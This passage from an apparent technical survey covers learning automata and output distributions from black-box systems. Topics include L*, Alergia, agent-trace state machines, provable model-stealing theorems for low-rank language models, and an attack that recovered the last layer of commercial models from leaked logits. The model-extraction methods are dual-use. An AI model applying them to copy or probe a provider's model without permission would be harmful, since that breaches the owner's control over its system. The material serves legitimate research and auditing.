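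Dana Angluin's L* algorithm, published in 1987, builds a state machine from two kinds of query. A membership query returns the system's answer to one chosen sequence. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed machine matches the system and, if it doesn't, returns a counterexample, a sequence on which the two disagree.

To make a membership query, the investigator starts a new conversation with the payment assistant, sends a sequence of ordinary (O) and mismatched (M) requests, and records the answer to a standard $100 test payment. We assume for now that the answers never vary. The investigator keeps the results in an observation table, with a row for each history and a column for each continuation.

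The table starts with the empty history and one column, for the test payment alone. The assistant approves the payment after the empty history, after O and after M, so nothing distinguishes these three histories yet. The first hypothesis is therefore a one-state machine that approves everything.

The equivalence query returns the history M M as a counterexample. The assistant refers the test payment after this history. The investigator adds M and M M to the main rows, together with every history that extends them by one request. The table is now inconsistent because the empty history and M have the same entry, but adding an M to each gives different answers. They can't belong to the same state, so the investigator adds a column for this continuation.

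| History | Test payment | M, then test payment |
|---|---|---|
| (none) | APPROVE | APPROVE |
| M | APPROVE | REFER |
| M M | REFER | REFER |
| O | APPROVE | APPROVE |
| M O | APPROVE | REFER |
| M M O | REFER | REFER |
| M M M | REFER | REFER |

The top three rows all differ, so each becomes a state. Each of the other rows matches one of these three, and these matches give the transitions. O leaves the state unchanged, and M moves to the next state until the last one. Filling in the table took 11 different sequences. If all the answers are correct, L* always finds the smallest correct machine. Each counterexample adds at least one state, so L* needs at most n − 1 counterexamples to find a machine with n states.

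An outside party has no one to answer an equivalence query, so they test the hypothesis on random sequences. Even if hundreds of sequences agree with it, the investigator can miss states that are hard to reach. Suppose the assistant began to refer everything only after ten mismatched requests, and the investigator tested random sequences of ten requests, with both kinds equally likely. Only one sequence in 1,024 would trigger the rule, and a set of 300 tests would miss it about three-quarters of the time.

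### When two rows differ by chance

L* assumes each sequence has one fixed answer. Suppose the assistant samples its answers and gives the one in the table 90% of the time. The chance that all 11 sequences return the expected answer is 0.9^11, or 31%. If the assistant answers the test payment after O with REFER, the row for O becomes REFER, APPROVE, which matches none of the others. L* then treats O as a new state and extends it with further queries, each of which may also return an unlikely answer.

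The simplest fix is to repeat each query and take the majority answer. With nine answers per sequence, or 99 requests in all, the chance of at least one wrong entry falls to about 1%. But majority answers hide differences in probability. If a single mismatched request lowered the approval rate from 88% to 73% and had no other effect, the majority answer would still be APPROVE, and the machine would not show the change.

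Storing frequencies avoids this. Two rows then count as the same unless a statistical test finds a difference in some column. A common test uses Hoeffding's inequality. If an answer appears f₁ times in n₁ trials for one row and f₂ times in n₂ trials for the other, the test accepts the two as equal when

$$\left|\frac{f_1}{n_1}-\frac{f_2}{n_2}\right| \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\tfrac{2}{\alpha}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_1}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_2}}\right)$$

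Here α controls how readily the test declares a difference. At α = 0.05, the square root is 1.36, so with 100 answers per row the frequencies must differ by more than 0.27. The test would therefore treat approval rates of 88% and 73% as equal, and would need about 330 answers per row to separate them. In the earlier example of the word "urgent", an ordinary comparison detected the same gap with 100 answers each. The test is more cautious because even this small table has 21 pairs of rows to compare in two columns, and each comparison could wrongly add a state. As a result, failing to find a difference is weak evidence that two histories lead to the same state.

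### A tolerance for probabilities that never repeat exactly

With neural networks, rows differ even without sampling noise. A recurrent neural network (RNN) processes a sequence one token at a time and stores its memory as a list of real numbers. Two histories almost never produce exactly the same list, so their next-token probabilities differ slightly, and L* would keep adding states. *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2019) solves this by treating two probabilities as equal if they differ by at most a tolerance t.

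In 2018, the same researchers used L* to extract ordinary state machines from RNNs that accept or reject sequences. They checked each hypothesis against the network's internal states, which outsiders can't see. The 2019 method instead samples sequences from both the network and the hypothesis, and compares the two models' predictions at every step. It produces a probabilistic deterministic finite automaton, in which each state has its own next-token probabilities, and the current state and the next token together determine the next state.

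Each table entry is the probability of a sequence's last token given the tokens before it. The table doesn't use the probabilities of whole sequences because they shrink with every token, so all long sequences would look equal under a fixed tolerance.

Because of the tolerance, the rows don't fall into natural groups. With t = 0.1, a probability of 0.60 counts as equal to 0.68, and 0.68 counts as equal to 0.76, but 0.60 doesn't count as equal to 0.76. Weiss and colleagues start with rough groups and split any group whose members lead to different groups after the same token. They then split the groups further until all members of each are within t of one another. After this second step, members of the same group may again lead to different groups, so they repeat the first step. Rounding the probabilities would give clean groups, but it would separate nearly identical values on either side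 of a rounding boundary.

The extracted machine depends heavily on t. On one network with 20 tokens, t = 0.1 produced a machine with a single state, whose most likely next token differed from the network's 37.6% of the time. Reducing t to 0.05 gave 152 states and lowered the disagreement to 9.3%. One likely reason is that the method compares probabilities token by token, and two distributions can pass this test even when the total variation distance between them is large. Suppose one state spreads its probability evenly over ten tokens and another over the other ten. No token's probability differs by more than 0.1, so at t = 0.1 the method treats the two states as equal, although they never produce the same token.

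#### Comparison with spectral extraction

The main rival, spectral extraction, works from the probabilities of whole strings. It arranges them in a matrix with a row for each beginning p and a column for each ending s, where the entry is the probability of p followed by s. Suppose a system with one state emits the letter A with probability q and stops with probability 1 − q. The string of i + j letters then has probability

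$$P(A^{i+j}) = q^{i}\cdot q^{j}(1-q)$$

Each row is q times the row above it, so the matrix has rank 1. In general, a system with k states gives a matrix of rank at most k. Spectral extraction uses the singular value decomposition, a standard matrix factorisation, to find a low-rank approximation, then turns this into a weighted automaton. The automaton is harder to read than a list of states, and rounding or approximation can make it output invalid probabilities, such as negative numbers. The next section covers the guarantees for low-rank distributions.

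Weiss and colleagues compared the methods on ten small RNNs trained on data from SPiCe, a sequence prediction competition, and on three trained on artificial languages that require unlimited memory. They also tested n-grams, which predict the next token from the last few, and Alergia, a method that learns from recorded sequences. The table shows how often each extracted model disagreed with the RNN about the most likely next token.

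| Data behind the RNN | Weiss and colleagues | Spectral | N-gram | Alergia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPiCe 0, 4 tokens | 8.4% | 5.3% | 9.6% | 35.3% |
| SPiCe 2, 10 tokens | 8.0% | 26.3% | 27.8% | 41.9% |
| SPiCe 4, 33 tokens | 30.1% | 45.3% | 9.9% | 63.9% |
| SPiCe 9, 11 tokens | 50.3% | 30.3% | 12.3% | 50.1% |
| Cycle of nine states | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.9% | 0.4% |
| Odd and even counts of two symbols | 0.0% | 0.0% | 18.9% | 2.0% |

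The tolerance method beat spectral extraction on eight of the ten SPiCe networks, even against the best of many sizes of spectral model for each network. It recovered the exact structure of all three artificial languages, with nine, five and four states. But n-grams, which are large tables of recent tokens, did best on six of the ten SPiCe networks, including those trained on natural language. On such data, they copied the network better than a state machine of up to 5,000 states.

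These scores measure only agreement on the top token, not how accurate the probabilities are. The networks were also tiny, with vocabularies of at most 60 tokens. The method can be applied to the transformers behind current language models, but Weiss and colleagues note that a transformer doesn't carry a single state from one token to the next, so the analogy with a state machine no longer holds.

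The larger obstacle for an outside party is that the method needs probabilities. If a service returns only text, the investigator has to estimate them from repeated conditional queries. A margin of 0.05 requires 385 answers per history, so a table of 5,000 histories would take about 1.9 million requests. Even then, a margin of 0.05 on each side uses up a tolerance of 0.1.

### Learning from samples when the caller chooses the inputs

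The RNNs above generate sequences by themselves, whereas the payment assistant responds to requests that someone else chooses. A Markov decision process describes systems like the assistant. The current state and the input together determine the probability of each possible output and next state.

In 2019, Tappler and colleagues adapted L* to learn such processes from samples alone. The investigator repeats each test sequence, counts the outputs that follow, and treats two rows of the observation table as the same unless a Hoeffding test finds a significant difference in their output frequencies. In their experiments, the resulting models were more accurate than those learned passively from the same amount of data.

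The method assumes that the current state, the input and the visible output together determine the next state. This assumption would fail if the assistant overlooked 10% of mismatched requests and its answers showed no sign of it. Two sessions that looked the same to the caller could then be in different states, and a small machine of this kind could only approximate the mixture.

A learned process can also guide the search for faults. In 2023, Shijubo, Waga and Suenaga combined this form of learning with black-box checking, which tests a system against a stated requirement. Suppose the company requires that the assistant approve no more than 5% of payments after two mismatched requests. The method learns a process, calculates which inputs are most likely to break the requirement in that process, and tries them on the real system. A statistical test then checks whether the violation is real.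 If the system behaves differently from the learned process, the method uses the new observations to improve the process. The method is useful even if the learned process is incomplete, because it checks any violation on the real system.

### Merging recorded runs with Alergia

When the investigator can't choose the inputs and has only a log of past runs, passive learning can be used. Alergia (Carrasco and Oncina, 1994) arranges the runs in a tree. Each node represents a history and records how many runs passed through it and what they did next. The algorithm then merges nodes whose continuations have similar frequencies.

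Suppose the payment assistant is now an agent that chooses its own steps before it decides. Of 800 recorded runs, 400 start by checking the account balance and 400 by searching a fraud list. The table shows what happens next.

| Steps so far | Runs | Approve | Refer | Check balance again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check | 400 | 240 | 80 | 80 |
| Check, check | 80 | 44 | 20 | 16 |
| Check, check, check | 16 | 11 | 5 | 0 |
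| Fraud search | 400 | 120 | 280 | 0 |

After one check, the agent approves 60% of the time, refers 20% and checks again 20%. After two checks, the figures are 55%, 25% and 20%. The largest difference is 0.05, and the Hoeffding limit at α = 0.05 is 1.36 × (1/√400 + 1/√80), or 0.22, so the two nodes are compatible. Alergia must also compare the nodes that follow them. The largest difference between the nodes after two and three checks is 0.20, which is below the limit of 0.49, so they are compatible too.

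All three nodes therefore merge into one with 496 visits. These led to 295 approvals, 105 referrals and 96 further checks, so the probabilities are 0.595, 0.212 and 0.194. A further check leads back to the same node, which turns a branch of the tree into a loop. In the resulting machine, a run that starts with a check has a 0.7% chance of containing at least four checks in a row, although no recorded run contains more than three.

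Alergia keeps the node after a fraud search separate because its referral rate is 70%, compared with 20% after one check. The difference of 0.5 exceeds the limit of 0.14 for two nodes with 400 runs each. With only 20 runs through each node, the limit would be 0.61 and Alergia would merge them. A machine with few states can therefore result from a simple system or a small log. With very large logs, the limit becomes so small that trivial differences keep nodes separate.

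A log contains only sequences that the system produced. Gold proved in 1967 that such examples alone can't identify every machine, since they never show what is impossible. Frequencies help, because a step that never follows a node in 400 visits is probably rare or impossible there. But methods with firm guarantees can require a lot of data. Weiss and colleagues cite one that needs about 13 million samples for a machine with two states and two symbols.

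The methods so far have different requirements:

| Method | Data | Probabilities needed |
|---|---|---|
| L* | Chosen sequences | No, but answers must not vary |
| Weiss and colleagues | Chosen sequences | Next-token probabilities |
| Spectral extraction | A grid of strings | Whole-string probabilities, or estimates of them |
| L* for Markov decision processes | Chosen inputs, repeated | No |
| Alergia | Recorded runs | No |

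### State machines of language-model agents

An agent built on a language model takes many steps per task, such as running commands, reading files and calling other software. Its recorded runs are long texts, and no two are identical, so a researcher has to sort the steps into categories before learning a state machine from them.

#### Alergia on a hacking agent

Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, used a language model to sort the steps taken by HackingBuddyGPT, an agent that tries to gain administrator rights on deliberately vulnerable computers. They ran the agent 20 times on each of 12 virtual machines, with DeepSeek V4 Flash as the underlying model and a limit of 20 turns per run. The same model then proposed categories for the agent's commands and the computer's responses, merged similar ones, and labelled every step. The Alergia algorithm turned the labelled runs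 into a Markov chain, a state machine with a probability on each transition.

On one computer, any user could run commands as administrator. In the chain, after discovering this, the agent used it immediately 30% of the time and otherwise explored further first. If each of the 20 runs reached that state once, the 95% interval for this figure would be 15% to 52%. Estimates for the larger chains are probably even less precise. One had 57 states, and 20 runs of at most 20 turns contain at most 400 steps, or about seven per state.

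Lopez-Miguel and colleagues tested whether the chains could help weaker models, but did not test the chains on held-out runs. They ran each model five times on each of the 12 computers. Ministral 14B succeeded in 1 of 60 runs without help, 7 with a short strategy that a stronger model had written from the chain, and 13 with a longer guide. It succeeded in 23 when a program followed the chain during the run and suggested one step at a time. The smaller Ministral 8B succeeded in 3 runs without help, 17 with step-by-step suggestions, and 1 with a list of the most common steps to success.

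The step-by-step gains are too large to be chance, and they show that the chains contain useful information about the tasks. They are weaker evidence that the states are right, because the program also discouraged repetition and detected dead ends, and a plain list of successful commands, given one at a time, might have worked as well.

#### One state for each kind of action

Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, use a simpler rule than Alergia. They merge all nodes that follow the same action, whatever came before it, and drop most transitions seen only once. A log with 24 kinds of action therefore gives 25 states, one for each action and one for the start. They got between 7 and 43 states from 12 public collections of agent runs, which covered programming, web browsing, desktop software and customer service.

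The main measure of fit was replay fitness, the share of steps in a new run for which the machine has a matching transition. It was at least 0.997 on every collection. Alergia's machines had about the same fitness but up to six times as many states. RPNI, a method designed for data that includes impossible sequences, produced machines with tens of thousands of states on several collections when given only real runs.

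High fitness is easy to achieve, since a machine with a single state that allows every action scores 1.000. Cho and colleagues therefore also tested runs that the machine should reject. On the labelled collections of real runs, it rejected all random sequences and at least 99.9% of real runs with their steps shuffled. It also rejected at least 93% of runs with two neighbouring steps swapped, but only 61% of telecoms customer-service runs with a step deleted.

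The drawback of the simple rule is that the machine's state records only the last action. The machine could not represent the payment assistant's lock, because an ordinary request leads to the same state whether two mismatched requests came before it or none. In the collections studied, one step of memory captured most of the predictable structure. Averaged over five collections, predicting the next action took 0.93 bits per step with the machine and 2.44 bits from overall frequencies alone, where fewer bits mean better prediction. Adding the last seven actions reduced the machine's figure to 0.73 bits.

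The machines also helped to predict whether a run would fail. A classifier that used how often a run visited each state, and the error rates and message lengths in each state, had an AUC of 0.70 to 0.94 on held-out runs. For SWE-agent, a programming agent, the AUC was 0.80, compared with 0.72 for a baseline that used simple statistics of the whole run. When the classifiers were matched and the baseline had a full set of sequence features, the AUCs were 0.813 with the machine and 0.793 without it, so much of the signal was available without the machine.

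After seeing about a third of each SWE-agent run, a warning system that ran during the task scored 0.904 on F1, a measure that combines missed failures and false alarms. Flagging every run would have scored slightly higher, at 0.914, because 84% of the runs failed. The AUC from the first quarter of each run was 0.66, which is better than guessing but far from reliable.

In another test, GPT-4.1 mini predicted an agent's next action from a prompt containing either the machine or a summary from an existing method, Agent Workflow Memory. Its predictions were more accurate with the machine on all eight collections, by between 0.8 and 25.3 percentage points. Accuracy also depended on how the machine was described. On one collection, it ranged from 49% to 65% across different descriptions, compared with 53% for Agent Workflow Memory.

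#### Testing whether the last state is enough

In a first-order Markov chain, the next step depends only on the current state. Tran-Truong and Le (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, make this assumption explicit and add checks for it. Their method groups similar steps into states, counts the transitions, and adds two final states for success and failure. If Q holds the transition probabilities between ordinary states and R the probabilities of moving directly from each to success, the chance of success within d steps from the starting state s₀ is

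$$R(d) = e_{s_0}^\top (I - Q^d)(I - Q)^{-1} R$$

where e selects the starting state and I is the identity matrix. For the merged node in the Alergia example, with approval counted as success, Q is 0.194 and R is 0.595. The agent approves within one step with probability 0.595, within two with probability 0.710, and eventually with probability 0.738.

One check compares the chain with a second-order one, which also uses the previous state. It uses the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a better fit and penalises extra parameters. The other uses a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the predicted and observed numbers of steps to success. Tran-Truong and Le accept a chain only if it passes both. In simulations, the combined check accepted all 30 sets of runs from a first-order chain and rejected all 15 from a process with longer memory. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test alone rejected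 none of those 15, so a chain can predict the number of steps to success and still misrepresent how runs move between states.

Tran-Truong and Le then generated 400 runs for each of seven agent designs, fitted chains to half of the runs and tested the chains on the other half. The predicted success curves were within 0.053 of the observed ones. But the runs came from known first-order chains with added noise, so the result shows that the method can recover a chain when there is one. They leave tests on real agent runs to future work.

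The figures from Cho and colleagues suggest that some real runs would fail the AIC check if each action counted as a state. For SWE-agent, the uncertainty about the next action was 1.06 bits given the last action and 0.80 given the last two. Across 2,000 runs averaging 87 steps, using the last two actions instead of one would improve the AIC fit by about 63,000 points and add a penalty of about 25,000 for the extra parameters.

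Pooling runs can also hide differences between tasks. If every task had success probability 0.731, two independent attempts at the same task would both succeed 53% of the time. If half the tasks had success probability 0.95 and half 0.512, the average would be the same, but both attempts would succeed 58% of the time. Tran-Truong and Le suggest using the difference between these rates to detect hidden variation that a single chain leaves out.

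### How much of the machine belongs to the model

The researcher's choice of categories can determine much of the machine's structure. For SWE-agent, Cho and colleagues grouped 175 commands into seven categories, which became 24 kinds of action once they added the type of message. Their rule then fixed the number of states at 25 before they looked at the order of any steps. In ATLAS, Alergia can merge only states with the same label, so the machine must have at least one state for each category in use.

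Categories can also reflect knowledge that the agent may not have used. ATLAS labels a response as exploitable if the labelling model judges that it reveals a weakness. The chain then shows the agent exploring further after an exploitable response, which looks inefficient, but the agent may not have recognised the weakness.

Cho and colleagues tested coarser categories that recorded only who sent each message. Replay fitness stayed at 0.999 or above, so it can't be used to distinguish a useful set of categories from one that discards nearly everything. The finer categories, however, predicted failure as well as or better than the coarse ones on 10 of 12 collections, with AUC gains of 0.05 to 0.20 on the four where the coarse version left at most three kinds of action. A conclusion about an agent is therefore more credible if it holds under several reasonable ways of categorizing the steps.

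The tools and the task also constrain the machine. An agent can't read a search result before it has searched, whichever model it uses. Cho and colleagues argue that these constraints explain more of the structure than the model does. They use runs by GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. A machine built from all four models' runs had a fitness of 1.000 on each model's runs. This result was nearly guaranteed, because the combined machine includes nearly every transition that any of the four made in the training runs.

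A stronger test is to build the machine from one model's runs and replay another model's runs on it. Average fitness was still 0.962 for airline tasks, 0.972 for retail and 0.990 for telecoms. The models therefore made mostly the same transitions, though fitness doesn't measure how often they made them. Failure predictors transferred less well, with an average AUC of 0.877 on the model whose runs they were trained on and 0.786 on the others. These results are consistent with the tools and task largely determining which steps can follow each other, and the model influencing how often each one does, which is what someone studying its output distribution wants to know.

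Properly separating the model's influence from that of its tools requires running several models with the same tools, and each model with several sets of tools. Suppose the software around the payment assistant, rather than the model, blocks approvals after two mismatched requests. Every model in that software would produce the same three states. A company that runs the software can swap the model and see that the block remains, but a customer who can only send payment requests can attribute the block only to the system as a whole.

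## Learning a whole output distribution with provable guarantees

The experiments in the previous section mostly judged an extracted machine by its most likely next token or by the steps it allowed. A more demanding goal is to build a copy whose whole output distribution is provably close to the original's in total variation distance. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^1000 possible replies of 200 tokens, so an investigator can't estimate their probabilities one by one. An efficient method would need only a polynomial number of queries, which grows no faster than a fixed power of the reply length, the vocabulary size and the accuracy required. No method can achieve this for every distribution, since the probabilities of different replies could be unrelated, but it becomes possible when the earlier tokens in a reply affect the later ones in only a few ways.

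### Rank, and an example with two hidden states

For each history length t, a distribution has a matrix with a row for each history of t tokens and a column for each future that completes the text. The layout is the same as in spectral extraction, but each entry is the probability of the future given the history. The matrix's rank is the smallest number of rows whose weighted sums can produce all the others. A distribution has rank at most r if its matrix for every t has rank at most r.

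Suppose the payment assistant works through a list of identical payments and writes A for each approval and R for each referral. It is in one of two states, lenient or strict, which an observer can't see. It approves with probability 0.9 in the lenient state and 0.3 in the strict one. It is equally likely to start in either state, and after each answer it switches state with probability 0.1. This is a hidden Markov model, a state machine whose visible outputs don't determine its current state.

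From a history h, an observer can calculate the probability b(h) that the assistant is now in the lenient state. Nothing else about the history affects what follows, so

$$P(f \mid h) = b(h)\,P(f \mid \text{lenient}) + (1-b(h))\,P(f \mid \text{strict})$$

Every row is a mixture of the same two rows, so the rank is at most two. The table shows the matrix for histories and futures of two answers.

| History | b(h) | Future AA | Future AR | Future RA | Future RR |
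|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.800 | 0.626 | 0.154 | 0.118 | 0.102 |
| AR | 0.300 | 0.302 | 0.178 | 0.202 | 0.318 |
| RA | 0.443 | 0.395 | 0.171 | 0.178 | 0.257 |
| RR | 0.128 | 0.191 | 0.186 | 0.231 | 0.393 |

The row for RA equals 0.286 times the row for AA plus 0.714 times the row for AR. The row for RR equals 1.345 times the row for AR minus 0.345 times the row for AA. An investigator can find these weights from the probabilities of the futures, without knowing that hidden states exist. By the same argument, a hidden Markov model with S states has rank at most S, and its rank can be much lower.

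Low rank allows a compact description. For each position in the text, the investigator keeps r basis histories and writes every other history as a weighted sum of them. The weights give the probabilities of the next token, and one small matrix per token and position updates the weights after each draw. A list of 20 payments then needs at most 40 matrices of four numbers each, instead of 1,048,576 probabilities for whole lists.

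### Why complete samples are not enough

Every low-rank distribution has such a description, but finding it from complete samples can take far too much computing time. The standard example is parity with noise. A source emits 100 random bits, then a final bit that is 1 if a secret subset of the 100 positions contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. Noise flips the final bit 10% of the time. The only thing about the history that affects later bits is whether the secret positions so far contain an odd or even number of 1s. Each history length therefore has at most two different rows, so the rank is at most two.

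About 330 samples contain enough information to identify the subset with 99% probability, because the right subset will predict the final bit better than any other. But there are 2^100 subsets to compare, or about 10^30. Partial progress doesn't help, since leaving out even one of the secret positions makes predictions of the final bit no better than chance. Computer scientists widely believe that no efficient algorithm can solve this problem from samples.

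Conditional queries make the subset easy to find. The investigator sets one of the first 100 bits to 1 and the rest to 0, then samples the final bit. It will be 1 about 90% of the time if the chosen position belongs to the subset and 10% of the time if it doesn't. With 15 samples per position, or 1,500 queries, majority votes identify the whole subset with more than 99% probability.

### From one example to every low-rank distribution

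Kakade, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Hidden Markov Models Using Conditional Samples*, asked whether conditional queries help as much with other low-rank distributions. They first assumed that the investigator can obtain exact conditional probabilities, and generalised the L* algorithm to this case. Their method keeps a few histories and test futures for each position, builds a compact description from them, and compares its predictions with the true probabilities on sampled texts. Each wrong prediction supplies a new history and a new future that raise the rank of the recorded matrix by one. For texts of length T, this can happen at most rT times. They prove that, for a vocabulary of two symbols, the method gets within any chosen total variation distance of the true distribution in polynomial time.

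Sampled continuations are harder to work with because the weights become unstable when the basis rows are nearly alike. In the table, the rows for AA and AR have lenient probabilities of 0.80 and 0.30. An error of 0.01 in the probability for a row between them changes that row's weight by 0.02. If the two basis rows were only 0.001 apart, the same error would change the weight by 10.

Their theorem for conditional samples therefore depends on a quantity they call fidelity, which has nothing to do with how faithfully a surrogate copies the original. It measures how clearly the rows differ in every direction in which they differ at all. For each pair of histories h and h′, they compute the overlap

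$$\sqrt{P(h)\,P(h')}\;\sum_f \frac{P(f \mid h)\,P(f \mid h')}{d(f)}$$

where d(f) is the average probability of the future f over the basis histories. A small non-zero eigenvalue in the matrix of these overlaps means that the rows barely differ in some direction. The distribution has fidelity Δ* if, for some choice of at most 1/Δ* basis histories at each position, every non-zero eigenvalue is at least Δ*. Dividing by d(f) keeps the measure from shrinking just because long futures are individually improbable. The parity example has a fidelity of 0.32 with 10% noise, however long the string.

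When the fidelity is high enough, a random sample of histories can serve as the basis. The algorithm samples continuations to estimate the overlaps, finds the weights by regression, and multiplies the resulting matrices to get the probability of any text. Most of the proof shows that the total variation distance grows only in proportion to the length of the text, since small errors in these matrices could otherwise grow exponentially. Kakade and colleagues thus obtain a polynomial bound that also depends on 1/Δ*. Some hidden Markov models have exponentially small fidelity, which makes the bound exponentially large. They had no evidence that such models are hard to learn, and left the question open.

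Liu and Moitra (2024) removed the fidelity condition in *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*. Their algorithm samples repeatedly to estimate the next-token distribution after a history, then stores the estimate and reuses it whenever that history recurs. The stored estimates define a distribution that differs slightly from the model's, but the algorithm can calculate its probabilities exactly, so noise no longer makes them inconsistent with each other.

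The algorithm then looks for basis histories that keep the weights small. In the table, the row for RR needs a weight of 1.345 if the basis is AA and AR, but all the weights lie between 0 and 1 if the basis is AA and RR. A basis that keeps the weights small in this way is called a barycentric spanner. The algorithm finds an approximate one from sampled histories and futures, because the full rows are too long to store.

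Errors can still multiply when the copy generates text, since every new token requires new weights in the next position's basis. One remedy is to replace the estimated distribution with the nearest one that the basis can represent using small weights. With an ordinary measure of distance, this can double the distance from the true distribution, and 20 doublings would multiply an error by about a million. Liu and Moitra instead choose the replacement by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

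$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

If the basis can represent the true distribution, replacing the estimate with the q that diverges least from it never increases the divergence between the true distribution and the estimate. Errors then add instead of multiplying.

The resulting theorem covers every distribution of rank S over texts of T tokens from a vocabulary of O tokens. The algorithm uses a number of conditional queries polynomial in S, T, O and 1/η and, with probability at least 1 − η, produces a copy within total variation distance η of the original. The copy can generate any amount of text without further queries, although it must solve an optimisation problem for each token.

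### Low rank in the logits of real language models

Hidden Markov models are too simple to write meaningful text, and the evidence for low rank in real language models concerns their logits, not their probabilities. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) studies a matrix with a row for each history h and a column for each pair of a future f and a token z. Each entry is the log-probability of z after h followed by f, minus the average log-probability of all tokens at that point. For example, if the payment assistant approves with probability 0.731, the entries are 0.5 for APPROVE and −0.5 for REFER.

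They built such matrices for many open models, using up to 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures from collections of text. To save space, they usually kept only the 50 most likely tokens after each future. They then computed the singular values, which show how much each additional unit of rank improves a low-rank approximation of the matrix. The i-th singular value was roughly proportional to i^−α, with α about 0.536 for OLMo-7B and slightly above 0.5 for most models.

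If α is above 0.5, then for any given relative accuracy some fixed rank is enough, however large the matrix, whereas below 0.5 the rank has to grow in proportion to the size of the matrix. The exponent hardly changed between smaller and larger matrices, which is some evidence that the pattern continues. In OLMo-1B before any training, α was only about 0.374, so the structure seems to come from training.

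A fixed rank can still be enormous when the exponent is just above the threshold. If the power law for OLMo-7B continued indefinitely, a rank of about 9,000 would account for half of the matrix's total squared size, but accounting for 90% would take a rank of more than 10 trillion. These extrapolations are very sensitive to the exponent.

#### Answering one prompt through others

Low rank implies that the row for one prompt is approximately a weighted sum of the rows for other prompts. Golowich and colleagues used this to continue a target prompt without sending it to the model during generation. At each step, they appended the text generated so far to each of the other prompts, sent these to the model, combined the returned logits using fixed weights, applied softmax and drew the next token.

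The method was tested on OLMo-1B with 50 Wikipedia extracts as targets. In the hardest version, the other prompts were nonsense made by shuffling tokens. The method's next-token distributions were still closer to the model's real ones, measured by KL divergence, than those of an earlier training checkpoint or of the same model with a shortened context. Its continuations generally reflected the content of the target.

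However, the team had to query the model with the target prompt followed by many different futures to calculate the weights. The experiment therefore doesn't show that someone can learn a model's response to a prompt without submitting that prompt. They suggest taking the weights from another model, since different models had similar relationships between prompts, but leave this for future work.

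#### A learning theorem for logits

In December 2025, Golowich, Liu and Shetty used this structure to prove a learning guarantee in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*. They assume a logit oracle, which accepts any text and returns the log-probability of every possible next token. They also assume that a rank-d matrix matches the model's logits with an average error of at most ε, over histories and futures that the model would typically produce. A polynomial-time algorithm then produces a copy whose total variation distance from the model is at most a polynomial in ε, d, the vocabulary size and the length of the text.

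The KL step from the earlier work doesn't carry over, because turning weighted logits into probabilities makes the optimisation problem non-convex, with no clear way to solve it efficiently. The new algorithm instead uses linear programming to find the weights for all positions together, with none larger than 2 in absolute value. It checks its predictions against the oracle on sampled futures and adds to its tests any future that exposes an error. Each addition gives new information about a d-dimensional space, so this happens only about d times per position, up to logarithmic factors.

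The theorem makes a demanding assumption about ε. Increasing the rank d reduces this approximation error but also increases the factor that multiplies it in the bound, so the error must fall as 1/d^C for some sufficiently large C. On OLMo2-1B, with 4,000 histories and 4,000 futures, Golowich and colleagues measured a decline of only about 1/d^0.1. At that rate, halving the error requires about 1,000 times the rank. They describe the theorem as the first end-to-end guarantee for a plausible abstraction of modern language models, but it doesn't yet give a useful bound for the model they measured.

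### Why samples are a poor substitute for logits

Conditional samples are enough to learn low-rank distributions because very improbable futures hardly affect total variation distance. Kakade and colleagues' algorithm ignores these futures, and Liu and Moitra's raises tiny next-token probabilities to a fixed minimum. In a logit matrix, however, the entry for a token that never appears in a sample can matter as much as any other entry.

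Golowich and colleagues illustrate the problem with a two-token example, which can be adapted to the payment assistant. Suppose the logit of APPROVE is 40 higher than that of REFER after one prompt, and 20 higher after another. A million samples for each prompt would almost certainly all be APPROVE. But an algorithm that takes weighted sums of logits might multiply both sets of logits by 1/40, reducing the gaps to 1 and 0.5. The copy would then approve with probability 0.731 after the first prompt and 0.622 after the second, a difference that could not be predicted from the identical samples.

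Measuring such logits directly takes many samples. If a token's logit is g below that of its only alternative, estimating its log-probability with a standard error of ε takes e^g/ε² samples. For a standard error of 0.1, that is about 15,000 samples at a gap of 5, 2.2 million at a gap of 10, and 49 billion at a gap of 20. With a logit oracle, the number of queries is the same for all three gaps.

The table compares the three kinds of access. A logit oracle is the strongest because a caller can use its probabilities to draw conditional samples, which are ordinary samples when the opening is empty.

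| Access | One query returns | Low-rank distributions | Low logit rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive samples | A complete output | Believed to be computationally hard, even at rank 2 | Believed to be computationally hard, even at rank 2 |
| Conditional samples | A completion of a chosen opening | Polynomial, by the theorem of Liu and Moitra | These theorems give no guarantee |
| Exact logits | Log-probabilities of all next tokens after a chosen text | Polynomial, by drawing conditional samples | Polynomial if the approximation error falls fast enough, by the theorem of Golowich and colleagues |

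### What numerical outputs once leaked

Some commercial services used to come close to providing a logit oracle, which is how Carlini and colleagues could recover the last layer of two OpenAI models. Their attack relied on a simpler kind of low rank. The last layer computes the logits as

$$z = Wg$$

where g is a list of d internal activations and W is a matrix with one row per token. Every list of logits therefore lies in a d-dimensional space, even if the vocabulary contains 100,000 tokens. If an investigator collects lists for more than d varied prompts and stacks them into a matrix, its rank will be d. This revealed a width of 1,024 for the model called Ada and 2,048 for Babbage.

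A singular value decomposition of the same matrix also recovers W, but only up to multiplication by an unknown invertible matrix G. Replacing W with WG and g with G⁻¹g leaves every logit unchanged, so the outputs are not enough to determine G. The attack also doesn't recover the earlier layers, which compute g from the text, so the recovered layer can't process a prompt on its own.

The providers' later restrictions make complete lists of logits hard to obtain. Services that still return log-probabilities often do so for only a few of the most likely tokens. This spares the investigator from estimating the probabilities that need the fewest samples, but not those that need the most.

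### From polynomial bounds to practical budgets

A polynomial bound can still be far too large to use. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, Kakade and colleagues prove that

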